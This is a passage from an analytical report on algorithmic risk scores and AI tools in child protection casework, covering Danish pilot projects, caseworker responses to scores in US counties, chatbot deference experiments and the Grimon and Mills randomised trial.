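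In the summer of 2021 a legal scholar raised the further objection that the law expects a caseworker to consider in each case which information about a child she needs, while the model collects the same data every time. Poul Schmith, which Ratner and Schrøder call the state attorney, had already found the tool lawful for both a trial and permanent use, and reaffirmed in March 2022 that the researchers could test it on real cases. The researchers gave up these tests anyway and decided to try the model only on invented cases, in workshops with caseworkers. The project manager explained that the approval depended on conditions such as agreement among experts in the field, which was lacking, and that relying on the approval would expose the team to even more criticism.

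### Municipalities X and Y: sorting the inbox

Two other municipalities, which Ratner and Schrøder call X and Y, began their projects in 2019, after the Gladsaxe scandal. Both wanted help with incoming email.

Municipality X received about 7,000 reports a year. Its model would read the emails and pick out the "red" ones that needed an immediate response. The head of strategy compared it to a wise senior employee caseworkers could consult. Expecting trouble, the municipality prepared answers for journalists, and the same manager told a technology magazine that X's model, unlike RISK's, did not profile citizens or make predictions. Ratner and Schrøder call it "un-ethicising" when people show that their own model is ethical by pointing to someone else's that is not. But the two models differed less than the manager suggested, because a model that labels a report urgent is also estimating something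 about a child.

The dispute over automation bias at RISK made X more cautious, so it ran its model in shadow mode. Caseworkers saw the model's labels only at weekly meetings, after they had set their priorities. Discussing one week's labels could still change how a caseworker read the next week's emails. The final evaluation found that the model's accuracy was rather low and that caseworkers did not trust it. X kept it running in shadow mode so that the IT department would keep its expertise and could perhaps develop the model later.

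Municipality Y tried to avoid merging data from several departments and making predictions, which its project manager regarded as the others' mistakes. Its model would find the reports in a mailbox and mark those whose wording suggested urgency. "We do not attempt to prioritise," the manager said. But staff will probably open the marked emails first, so marking them also sorts the queue.

The project team named the model "Naomi Notifications" and introduced it as a new colleague, more like an intern than an expert. Experienced staff were to check its work closely for three months. They regarded it as a search function like the one in a word processor, assumed it could not improve, and gave little feedback. An evaluation found no sign that the model had affected their work.

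Y's model ran on Microsoft's cloud. The European Court of Justice's *Schrems II* ruling made European customers of American cloud services responsible for assessing whether foreign authorities could access their data. Y's data protection officer thought a Danish municipality could not make this assessment, so Y did not extend the model to other departments. The model also began to mark emails incorrectly, and the team stopped using it. In spring 2022 a new manager asked what the model cost and was told 40,000 kroner a year (roughly €5,400), and Y switched it off.

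| Project | Role its makers planned | Role that remained in 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gladsaxe | Sorting the queue, and choosing who enters it | None; the model was never finished |
| RISK | Advising | None in real cases; workshops with invented ones |
| Municipality X | Sorting the queue and advising | Shadow mode |
| Municipality Y | Sorting the queue by marking emails | None |

Nobody in Denmark proposed a default, a binding output or an automatic decision, so the models only moved from one weaker role to another. Most of this reduction was also in the models' design rather than their use. Gladsaxe's model never ran, RISK's caseworkers saw the score only after making up their minds, and X's caseworkers saw the labels too late to use them. Y's email marker, the simplest of the four, got furthest into everyday work.

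### Whether controversy was the cause

Ratner and Schrøder conclude that the makers gave their models less and less agency as they became more aware of possible controversy, both from one project to the next and within projects. Some of their evidence is direct. RISK's project manager cited the prospect of more criticism as a reason to stop. X adopted shadow mode because of the debate about automation bias, and Y designed its model in response to the complaints about Gladsaxe and RISK.

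The evidence about how the projects ended is more mixed. X's model would probably have stayed in shadow mode even without a scandal, since it was inaccurate and the staff did not trust it. Ratner and Schrøder themselves attribute the end of Y's model to poor training, a poor evaluation and data protection law. The manager's question about cost added to these problems. In Gladsaxe the legal obstacle came before the scandal, but the scandal removed the political support that the profiling plan needed for a change in the law.

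The comparison between projects is weaker still. RISK and Gladsaxe started in the same year, before any controversy, and the plan for RISK already gave its model a smaller role. X and Y wanted to deal with a full inbox, and a municipality with that problem might choose an email sorter in any political climate. Because four different organisations ran the four projects, it is hard to separate the effect of controversy from the effect of each organisation's needs.

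The idea of an ethical plateau does not help much in working out what stopped a model. Ratner and Schrøder adopt a definition from Nick Seaver that covers everything that supports or limits the range of ethical possibility, with no sharp line between technical and social limits, so a cloud ruling and a newspaper scandal can both belong to the plateau. The interviews also date largely from 2021 and 2022, when the managers knew what had happened to the models and could have given neater reasons than they had at the time.

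Experience abroad suggests that public controversy is neither necessary nor sufficient to stop a model. In New Zealand, according to Jørgensen and colleagues, a new minister took office in 2014 and within weeks halted a study that would have given every newborn a risk score. The public learned of it only the following July, though academics had already criticised the plans. In England, the press attacked councils that used predictive models on families, and a trial in three local authorities found no evidence that such models predicted risk well, yet development continued with little interruption. Jørgensen and colleagues point to money, since English councils had lost much of their central funding and a government programme paid them for identifying "troubled families" and turning their lives around.

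Controversy therefore explains fairly well what Danish organisations no longer dared to propose after 2018, but less well what happened to the models they built.

### Whether a smaller role was a better one

Ratner and Schrøder chose not to measure the projects against ethical principles, so they neither praise nor blame anyone when they report that a model was given less agency. Whether the change was an improvement depends on what the models would have got wrong and what they would have caught, and the projects produced little evidence about either.

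The case for the smaller role is strongest in municipality X. The municipality ran the model in shadow mode, so it discovered the model's low accuracy without making an urgent email wait behind a harmless one. The 24-hour rule would have limited any such wait, but even a few hours matter to a child in acute danger.

RISK lost a chance to gather important evidence when it fell back on workshops with invented cases. Such workshops can show how caseworkers react to a score, but not whether children fare better. The randomised trial might have shown this, and none of the other projects planned one. Meanwhile, caseworkers went on assessing well over 100,000 reports a year without the model, and nobody found out whether it would have improved their assessments or made them worse.

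No error rate, even a rough one, exists for the Gladsaxe model. Without the model, some families were spared an unwelcome call, but some children in trouble may have gone unnoticed for longer. The help offered was to be voluntary, so a false alarm would have been less harmful than one that led to a compulsory investigation, though parents may not feel free to refuse an offer from child protection. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that in all three countries, social workers and families with experience of the system had little or no part in deciding the models' purpose.

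Reducing a model's role in response to criticism is also risky, because the result can only be as good as the criticism. The objection to RISK's age bias was justified. The technology magazine was much less fair when it described RISK as a shadow version of the Gladsaxe model, since RISK scored only children whom somebody had already reported and used only data that caseworkers could access.

### Danish policy since 2023

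Gladsaxe had argued that it is less intrusive for a computer to read people's data than for an employee to read it. In 2023 the Danish data protection authority, Datatilsynet, took almost the opposite view when it assessed Copenhagen's plan to use a model to identify residents who would benefit from rehabilitation or training. It held that AI can find connections and draw conclusions far beyond what a human caseworker could, so its use needs a clearer legal basis than the general duties in the Social Services Act. The authority had reached a similar result in 2022 on Asta, a tool that estimated how long newly unemployed people would remain in contact with the job centre, and the supplier withdrew the tool. Küçüksu and Olsen, in *AI i den offentlige sektor*, criticise the Copenhagen opinion for generalising about AI without explaining what made this system so intrusive.

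Although neither opinion concerned child protection, municipalities assessed reports about children under similarly general duties in the same act while RISK was running. The RISK researchers' doubts therefore look reasonable in hindsight, regardless of what the state attorney had told them.

The effects reached well beyond child protection. Municipalities paused preventive and early-detection projects that resembled Copenhagen's, according to their association, KL. The government, municipalities and regions had launched 40 AI projects between 2020 and 2022, and Küçüksu and Olsen report that only 6 of the 22 completed projects went into operation. The most common obstacle was problems with data, followed by legal uncertainty. These obstacles are another reason to doubt that scandal alone held back the child protection models.

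Danish politicians have since begun to provide the legal basis. A January 2026 order, published in the official legal database Retsinformation, allows municipalities to use AI for pattern recognition and profiling to support employment casework. Oversight has changed as well. Gladsaxe had considered it an advantage that staff could not see inside the black hole, but in 2026 the parliamentary ombudsman, Folketingets Ombudsmand, asked the municipality of Aarhus whether it understood the criteria and patterns behind any profiling it did.

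In child protection itself, the known uses are modest. KL's *Københavns Kommune; Bedre kommunikation til unge og forældre vedr. underretninger* describes an assistant Copenhagen has built to help staff with the letters parents and young people receive after a report. The assistant affects how a family first hears of the report but has no part in assessing it. Blom's *Historisk KI-gjennomgang* (2026) reports that Norway's data protection authority went further in principle in October 2026, when it concluded that three municipalities may use AI in child protection. That conclusion doesn't settle how much the AI may decide, since both a letter-writing assistant and a risk score count as AI.

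Denmark may pass a general law on AI in public administration. The government dropped a first draft from February 2026 when it called an election. The new government's programme, as summarised by Københavns Kommune (2026), promises a "massive" investment in AI to make public administration better and faster. A second draft, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forslag til lov om offentlige myndigheders og organers udvikling og anvendelse* (2026), went out for comment on 14 September. It would give public bodies a general legal basis for using AI on personal data, presumably including in child protection. A cybersecurity adviser quoted in Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026) objects that the draft does not state clearly enough how people will keep control. Computerworld's *AI buldrer ind i den kommunale sagsbehandling* (2026) reports that the social workers' union sees opportunities but has also issued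 warnings. The article predicts that the law will bring caseworkers more help, up to recommendations on the next step in a case. RISK was planned for a similar advisory role before it was abandoned. The law could remove the legal doubt that helped to stop RISK, but the researchers also stopped because they expected more public criticism, which a new law may not reduce.

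## How caseworkers use scores, rankings and drafted text

Many Danish caseworkers in the RISK pilot could do little with a score that came without reasons. Some American counties showed such scores to the people who screen real reports, and two studies from 2026 describe how those screeners responded to them.

### Before the discussion or after it

In Allegheny County, a call screener sees the score, or the label that replaces it, before deciding. Seeing a score early can steer the questions people ask about a family. In Douglas County, Colorado, a team of caseworkers reads the report, discusses it and reaches a view before opening the score, so they have already voiced their opinions in front of colleagues when they see it.

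Caseworkers and models also use different information. The Douglas County tool calculates its score from 460 pieces of data about a family's past contact with child welfare and public benefits, and does not use the report that has just come in. In Daniel's case, the score could reflect a report about the family from three years ago, but not that he has been hungry for two weeks. The caseworkers would know both. They might also know that the family already sees a counsellor, or that the person who phoned is in the middle of a custody dispute. A low score therefore doesn't contradict an alarming report, and a caseworker who sets the score aside may be using it as its designers intended.

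### What the teams in Douglas County said

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of these discussions. The county videotaped 52 meetings, and research assistants could transcribe 41 of them, covering 207 reports. Because a randomised trial was under way, only some teams could open the score.

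Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, including about three minutes on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and three on deliberation. Teams with access to the score then opened it. Like Allegheny County's, the score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts removal from home within two years. A chart beside it showed the predicted removal rate at each score, which was under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20, but the caseworkers discussed only the score itself.

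When the score matched the team's view, team members remarked that it "makes sense" or "sounds about right" and went on to the next report. The researchers found no instance of anyone questioning a matching score. But the tool does not take the current report into account, whether or not its score matches the team's view.

Scores in the middle frustrated caseworkers because the team had to answer yes or no on every report, and these scores didn't support either answer. One caseworker called 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another thought such scores useless. Teams could have used the chart to decide what chance of removal justifies an investigation, then applied that threshold to every score, but none in the transcripts did.

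When the score conflicted with the team's judgment, the team looked for a flaw in the score. They suspected that it gave too much weight to old history or to particular factors such as alcohol, or that it missed context. In one case of suspected neglect with a score of 19, a caseworker defended closing the report by saying that nothing in it suggested the boy was malnourished and that he had eventually come home from school.

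Some of these explanations were reasonable. One team thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a parent the child did not stay with overnight, while the new report was about a household with a step-parent. Others were wrong. One caseworker expected a low score because the only history was a drink-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records. The caseworkers had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials.

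Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score, both towards intervention. In one, the team had meant to close a report of physical abuse until a score of 16 led a caseworker to point out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's lacerations. In the other, the team had meant to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, they alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a single investigation. Two reports out of 207 is about 1%, but the rate among reports with a score is higher, because only some of the 207 had one. The article does not give that number, but if it was half, the score changed about 2% of those decisions.

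The researchers also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations. Their logistic regression gave a coefficient of −0.02 per point (standard error 0.04, p = 0.72), so each extra point multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 0.98, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. But the estimate is imprecise. Between scores of 8 and 19, the 95% confidence interval runs from a two-thirds fall in the odds to almost a doubling. As in the university admissions study, even a clear association would not have measured the score's influence on decisions. The recorded changes of mind are better evidence of influence, because the team stated its view before it saw the score.

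They could still miss some influence. The teams made a game of guessing the score before opening it, so they were already discussing it before they saw it. In one discussion, caseworkers worried that a supervisor would reverse their decision to close a report "because of the score". The teams also knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with access to the tool in the larger trial were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, which fits the direction of the two changes.

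### Morning teams with a score, afternoon teams without

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) draws on far more data, from one of the largest counties in a western state. In December 2021 the county introduced a very similar tool, with the same scale of 1 to 20 and the same predicted outcome. The person leading a screening meeting saw the score with a colour, from green to red, and a category, from "very low" to "very high".

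The county's case management software could display the score only in morning sessions. Whether a report went to a morning or an afternoon team depended largely on when someone phoned, which has little to do with how much danger a child is in. The limitation therefore created something close to an unplanned randomized experiment.

The dataset has about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023, each for one child in one report. The estimates of the effect of having the score available use about 22,800 of these records, for which the researchers knew who had led the meeting. The figures in the table are sums of coefficients from the researchers' fullest models and show the percentage-point change in the share of reports that teams screened in.

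| Risk category | When the score was available | When the team used the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | −3.7 | −1.8 |
| Low | −4.0 | −9.1 |
| Medium | −2.2 | −8.6 |
| High | +4.8 | −4.2 |
| Very high | +1.6 | −1.7 |

Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the tool reduced investigations of low-risk families and did not increase them for high-risk families. The right-hand column supports this, but the left-hand column suggests that teams with access also investigated more of the high-risk reports. In the left-hand column, the difference between the high and very low categories is 8.5 points and statistically clear. That column deserves more trust because it relies on a software limitation, which did not depend on anyone's choice to consult the score. The right-hand column does depend on that choice, and the person leading the meeting may have consulted the score mainly in puzzling cases.

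Even so, the estimates are fragile. The paper describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare the gap between morning and afternoon teams before the launch with the gap after it. According to its limitations section, this was impossible because the timestamps from before the launch were too unreliable to distinguish morning from afternoon sessions. Nobody can therefore check whether morning teams had always decided differently. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was 11 in both. This 11-point gap is in the opposite direction to most of the figures in the table, so the result depends heavily on which records and adjustments are used.

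The abstract also reports that the score moved cases towards a less intrusive assessment and away from formal investigation. But in the fullest model, when teams used the score for families with the lowest scores, the share sent to the informal track fell by 8 percentage points and the share sent to formal investigation rose by 6.

The finding about colour is more convincing. Children just below and just above the border between orange and red have almost the same predicted risk, but their reports have different colour markers. Teams screened in more reports just above this border and sent more of them to formal investigation. At most of the other borders nothing changed, and at one there was an unexpected drop. With several borders and two outcomes to test, a single positive result could be chance, but it fits the way the Colorado teams focused on extreme scores and gave little weight to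 the rest.

The effects faded over time, even though more meeting leaders were consulting the score. They may have learned to predict the score, or they may have opened it out of routine and ignored it. Vaithianathan belongs to the research centre that helped Douglas County develop its tool, which is a reason to read the favourable conclusions carefully. Neither study establishes whether children were safer, a question that Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills examined in a randomised trial.

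### Earlier interviews in Allegheny County

Hao-Fei Cheng, Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed call screeners in Allegheny County for two papers published in 2022. The screeners gave much the same reasons for departing from the score as the Colorado teams did later. They knew things about a family that weren't in the data, and they had their own ideas, sometimes only guesses, about what raised the score. They also cared about a child's immediate safety, while the model predicted whether the child would be removed from home within two years.

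In interviews, Allegheny screeners described pressure from the organisation to go along with the score, which hardly comes up in Colorado. In Douglas County the score was only a topic for discussion, whereas in Allegheny the highest scores set a default that only a supervisor could override. A caseworker who needs permission to disagree will presumably disagree less often, whatever she thinks of the model.

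Cheng and colleagues also compared the screeners' decisions with those the model alone would have produced. The gap between the shares of Black and white children screened in would have been 20 percentage points under the model, but was 9 points in practice. The screeners attributed the smaller gap to looking at the whole case and correcting for the model's weaknesses. The figures fit this explanation but do not confirm it, because the screeners' habits could have narrowed the gap without any deliberate correction. The explanation also comes from interviews, and Justesen and Plesner found at the debt office that caseworkers' accounts of the model did not match their calls.

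### Automation bias and selective adherence

Critics of these tools mostly fear automation bias, which can lead a caseworker to follow a wrong score or overlook a danger because the system gave no warning. De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast this with algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a model even after clear evidence that it is more accurate than people. In the research they review, complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance, while having to answer to others reduces it. A Colorado caseworker had to justify her view to a whole team, so automation bias was less likely there.

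A fault in the Allegheny software caused it to display miscalculated scores for some reports, and the screeners did not know which. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was miscalculated, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The screeners evidently had enough other information to notice that something was wrong.

Selective adherence means following advice only when it fits one's prior beliefs. The Colorado teams did something like this, although their beliefs were about a particular case. A team that follows a score only when it agrees with it will make the decision it would have made without the score, perhaps with more confidence. The more serious worry is that an official will accept a harsh prediction about a member of a distrusted minority but ask for more evidence about everybody else. Even an unbiased model could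 then contribute to biased decisions.

Researchers in the Netherlands tested both tendencies in a series of experiments. Participants judging teachers received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. Automation bias would have led participants to follow the algorithm more readily than the expert. They did not, although they could still have trusted both too much.

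The second experiment had the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm made no significant difference.

A third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory risk model. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the result could also reflect ordinary differences between civil servants and the public. It is still reasonable to suspect selective adherence among officials, although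 these experiments did not confirm it.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

A newer experiment found much stronger deference. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps and other benefits but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as whether a pensioner may deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked without help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question, and the researchers set the share of correct suggestions at between 53% and 100%.

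Without suggestions, caseworkers got 49% of the answers right. The best chatbots, which gave at most two wrong suggestions in 45, raised this by 27 percentage points, while the worst raised it by 8 points.

Although the chatbot improved accuracy on average, its wrong suggestions made caseworkers less accurate. On the 35 questions for which some participants had seen a wrong suggestion, the control group answered 38% correctly. A correct suggestion raised that share to 73%, and an incorrect one lowered it by 18 points. On the easiest questions, which three quarters of the control group had answered correctly, a wrong suggestion reduced the share of correct answers to about 30%.

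Replacing a wrong chatbot suggestion with a right one raised the share of correct answers by more than 50 percentage points. By this measure, the chatbot had far more effective authority than anything in the two child protection studies, although it only made suggestions. Different working conditions probably explain much of the gap. The benefits caseworkers worked alone on unfamiliar rules, took well under a minute per question and had agreed not to look anything up. The child protection teams had 12 minutes and information that the model lacked.

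The same caseworkers also followed the chatbot too little. When every suggestion was correct, they still got only 65% of the hard questions right. Once the chatbot's accuracy passed about 80%, further improvements brought smaller and smaller gains, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". Participants reported following roughly 70% of the suggestions however good the chatbot was, and the correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. They could not tell good suggestions from bad ones, so neither "too trusting" nor "too sceptical" describes them well, and a general warning to be careful would probably have made them reject some of both.

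A multiple-choice test is an artificial setting, and 37% of participants failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main analysis because distraction is also part of the job. At work, caseworkers could look up the rule, but they might also stop using the chatbot. Use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot of such a chatbot in Los Angeles, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. Digital Government Hub also reports a 40% improvement in accuracy, but this figure appears to come from the multiple-choice experiment, so it is not separate evidence. The developer's summary, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, emphasises the benefit for newer staff, but years of experience were only weakly related to performance in the experiment.

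### How a ranked queue decides who gets attention

Caseworkers can question a score or reject a chatbot's answer, but a ranking is harder to dispute because they may never open the files at the bottom.

Suppose an office receives 100 reports a day and has time to read 60 of them properly. Moving a report from 20th place to 1st gets it read an hour or two sooner, while moving it from 70th to 50th determines whether anyone reads it that day. The ranking therefore has the most authority around 60th place, and the number of staff determines where that point is. If two caseworkers call in sick, the ranking has power over more families, even though the model and scores haven't changed. If staff can read every report within a few hours, the ranking has very little authority.

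A case's place in the queue can also affect how carefully people consider it. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a team had one hour to discuss up to four reports. On busy days, the supervisor who led the meeting decided any leftover reports alone. No model set the order there, but one that did would help determine which reports the team discussed and which the supervisor decided alone.

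Das and colleagues found that many entries in the Canadian federal government's AI register describe tools that prioritise work or flag unusual cases. Officials can still escalate or dismiss a case, but in the researchers' analysis, part of their discretion has shifted to an earlier step, when a person or system selects the cases they see.

The Canada Border Services Agency's Fuzzy Search compares names across several datasets, ranks the possible matches and flags travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. But its entry has almost nothing on how officers treat a flag. They might regard it as a hint or as an order to search, which would make a large difference to a traveller matched by mistake. Das and colleagues read register entries but did not observe officers at work, so they can identify where a ranking could influence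 decisions but not how much it does. The register may also omit relevant systems. Chinook, which has a documented role in processing applications for visas and for work and study permits, does not appear in it by name.

An office that looks only at the cases its model ranks highly will find its problems there, and may take this as proof that the model works. To find out what the model misses, staff have to read a random sample of low-ranked cases, which takes up time the ranking was meant to save.

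### Summaries and drafted reasons

Suppose Daniel's file is 60 pages long and a language model summarizes it in a paragraph. One summary might begin: "Third report in two years. Teacher describes two weeks of hunger." Another might begin: "Teacher describes two weeks of hunger. Mother says her benefit payment stopped." Every sentence in both could be true, and neither recommends anything. But a caseworker who reads the first is likely to think of neglect, and one who reads the second may think of phoning the benefits office.

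The Colorado teams listed what the score had left out so that it wouldn't mislead them. They could do this because they had read the report themselves. A caseworker who has read only a summary cannot make such a list. She can check that every sentence in the summary is correct and still not know that the benefit payment stopped, because the summary left it out.

Das and colleagues describe this change as a shift of discretion from interpretation to verification. In one example, a system highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' applications to hire temporary foreign workers. The officer still decides, but someone has already chosen which kinds of detail count as essential, and the system may not highlight an unusual fact in the file that helps the applicant. Widely used tools can also make officers' interpretations more alike, which is an improvement if they used to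 treat similar applicants differently, but harmful if they all now overlook the same thing.

Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested how well a language model finds relevant information in child welfare files. They worked with a large Canadian agency that wanted to know why some families stayed in the system longer than expected. Its caseworkers write a service plan for each family, with objectives such as learning to resolve conflicts without violence, and record every visit and conversation in case notes. The researchers asked Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, which notes were relevant to the objectives and compared its answers with labels they had assigned by hand.

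The researchers found that such tools could signal progress on a case or departures from the plan, but failed to detect developments that take discretionary judgement and social work training to recognise. Those were the areas where practitioners wanted support. A caseworker who relied on the summary would not know that such a development was missing. Newer models are considerably stronger and probably miss less. The test used stored notes, so it shows what a summary might lose but not how a caseworker would act on the summary. There is demand for such tools. Moon and colleagues cite research in which caseworkers for homeless people valued summaries as a way to tailor services to their clients.

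If a model drafts a notice that an allegation against a parent is substantiated before the caseworker has made up her mind, the draft acts as a default, because she has to delete a finished letter to reach the other result. If she makes the finding first and the model only writes it up, the draft has less influence, but she may still miss flaws in her reasoning. People sometimes discover that their reasons are weak when they try to write them down, and a caseworker may not discover this if a model can write a fluent justification for either finding. An agency could test this by giving drafts to some caseworkers, having others write their own, and comparing how often each group revises a finding.

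Older models gave caseworkers a result with hardly any reasons. *Decision-supporting algorithms in the public sector* (Næsborg-Andersen, Hammerslev and Ullits, 2023) examines this problem through caseworkers' experiences with Asta, the Danish tool for newly unemployed people. Caseworkers must be able to explain their decisions, and the paper argues that automation bias and an opaque model can both undermine this. A language model supplies plenty of reasons, but a caseworker who signs a letter with persuasive reasons has not necessarily decided for those reasons, and a parent who reads the letter cannot tell.

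### When software acts in the case file

An AI agent is a language model that can operate other programs, for instance to open a file, request a document or send a letter. Trelleborg's robot did similar things by following fixed rules, whereas an agent chooses at least some of the steps itself. Those steps can affect the outcome long before anyone makes a decision. An agent might send Daniel's mother a request for proof of her benefits with a ten-day deadline, then record that she did not reply. She would then appear to the caseworker to have failed to cooperate, because the record would not show that the letter had gone to an old address.

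The growth of AI in public services is easier to document than its effect on caseworkers. According to *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), AI has moved from pilot projects into routine use in the public systems where American social workers practise. It cites a federal audit of 11 agencies in which the number of AI uses nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024. Such counts combine trivial tools with important ones and do not show whether anyone checks the results. To learn how much authority an AI agent has over a case, researchers would need to log every step it took and the documents it did not request, then compare that log with what caseworkers do in similar cases.

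The Colorado findings may also be a poor guide to these newer systems. The teams' most persuasive reason for disregarding a score was that the tool did not use the text of the report in front of them. Eiermann and colleagues ask how caseworkers will respond to models that can also analyse the written allegations. Caseworkers using such a model could no longer dismiss a high score because it did not take the child's injuries into account.

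## Whether a model, a person or both together decide better

The Colorado screening teams mostly kept to their own view of a report, whatever the model's score. To find out whether that was good for children, researchers need to compare caseworkers alone, the model alone, and caseworkers with the model. In the main trial in child protection, researchers could directly compare only caseworkers with and without a score, and had to estimate how the model would have done alone.

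### A trial with 4,681 children

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. The figures here come from their February 2026 version. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. Software randomly assigned each household to a group with or without a risk score, and a household normally stayed in its group if it was reported again.

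The tool is much like Douglas County's, which also predicts removal from home without using the new report. A score of 1 means a chance of removal below 0.5%, a score of 15 means 14% and a score of 20 means 48%. Given one child who is later removed and one who is not, the model ranks the removed child higher about 76% of the time.

Each weekday morning, teams of about five caseworkers read out the new reports, looked up each family's history and agreed on whether to investigate. They chose to investigate about 30% of children. They were free to ignore the score. Their notes record a score for 73% of the decisions where one was available, and some teams probably looked at it without writing it down.

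Grimon and Mills then linked the children to statewide hospital records. These depend less on the agency's own actions than removals or repeat reports do, because a hospital treats a broken arm regardless of who screened the report. The researchers counted six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, starting 30 days after the referral: urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, exposure to drugs or alcohol, confirmed maltreatment, and assault or self-harm. They put these on a common scale and averaged them into a "harm index".

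Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer injury admissions, or 0.034 fewer per child against a control average of 0.166. Their harm index was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than those who did not.

### How firm the result is

The estimated 21% drop in injury admissions is uncertain, with a p-value of 0.068 and a 95% confidence interval from about 43% fewer admissions to 2% more. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the decreases is significant at the 5% level on its own. The decrease in the harm index, which combines the six, is narrowly significant. Grimon and Mills had registered the index's components in advance but not the method of combining them, and other methods give p-values between 0.045 and 0.10.

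Much of the benefit may have gone to very few children. The share of children in the worst 1% of the harm index was 60% lower with the score, a difference of about 20 children (p = 0.004, in an analysis that was not preregistered). Children in this group were between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above the mean. If the 20 averaged 6 standard deviations above it, they would account for nearly all of the improvement in the index. Sparing 20 children severe harm would be a considerable achievement, but a difference that small can also arise by chance.

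The randomisation went wrong in places. An error overwrote the group assignments of 238 children, whom Grimon and Mills excluded. Another 80 children moved from the control group to the group with the score. A later fix made large sibling groups with no listed mother too likely to get the score. A group of three, for example, had a one-in-eight chance of being in the control group instead of one in two. The analysis adjusts for this. Under the most pessimistic assumption about the 80 children who moved, the effect on the harm index shrinks to 0.041 and its p-value rises to 0.101.

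Some checks suggest the effect was real. Children whose team tried to open a score but found it temporarily unavailable did no better than the control group, although this comparison was too small to provide much evidence. Less urgent hospital visits did not fall, so families were probably not just avoiding hospitals. The trial provides fairly good evidence that the score helped some children, but only a poor estimate of how much.

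### Who gained, and how

Without the score, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children had worse hospital records than other children. With it, these gaps were 55% to 82% smaller, but none of the four changes is statistically significant. An earlier draft reported a highly significant result from a joint test, but Grimon and Mills later traced that result to an error in how their software ran the test.

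Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 43 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child, while for teams with it the difference was 2 points. However, the sample included only 170 Black children, and the estimated reduction is about half as large and no longer statistically significant if hospital records are also used to identify race.

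Teams with the score did not investigate more children or shift their investigations towards children with high scores, so on average the score had very little effective authority. Yet the teams seem to have chosen better. Among children they decided not to investigate, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when they had the score, so they missed fewer children who would later come to harm. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children these teams chose to investigate, compared with 6% in the control group.

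Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation. Teams with the score wrote slightly more about siblings and custody, and used words such as "new" and "prior" slightly more often. Nearly all the benefit came from difficult cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes. But Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any number, high or low, would have reminded the teams to consider the family's history. If so, a written reminder on the meeting form might have worked as well as the tool, which cost about $280,000 over two years.

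### Estimating what the model would have done alone

No group in the trial left the decision to the model. State law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score, and forbids one if the report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect. Grimon and Mills therefore used the control group to work out what might have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, the same share as the teams investigated. The table shows how they filled in each child's outcome.

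| | The model would investigate | The model would not investigate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The team investigated** | Use the child's actual outcome | Assume the child would have been no worse off without the investigation |
| **The team did not investigate** | Subtract an assumed benefit from the child's actual harm | Use the child's actual outcome |

The benefit in the lower left cell is unknown, so the study uses many values. It subtracts each assumed benefit from the child's harm index, but does not let the result fall below the index of a child with no relevant hospital visits. For any assumed benefit below one standard deviation, teams with the score did better than the hypothetical model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

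The assumption in the upper right cell favours the model, because some children would have suffered if nobody had visited. The model would therefore probably have done worse than estimated. This conclusion does not follow if investigations themselves harm some children, and the method also assumes that every child benefits by the same amount. Grimon and Mills write in their abstract that people and algorithms together "would outperform algorithmic automation", which is a stronger claim than this estimate can support.

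The comparison is also uneven because the teams had heard the allegation, which the model did not use. A model that could use it might do much better on its own.

They also asked whether the county should have made investigation compulsory at the highest scores. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when it could (p = 0.07 for the difference). Teams that could see the score had apparently found many of the children a compulsory rule would have caught. Leaving every decision to the model would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for those children.

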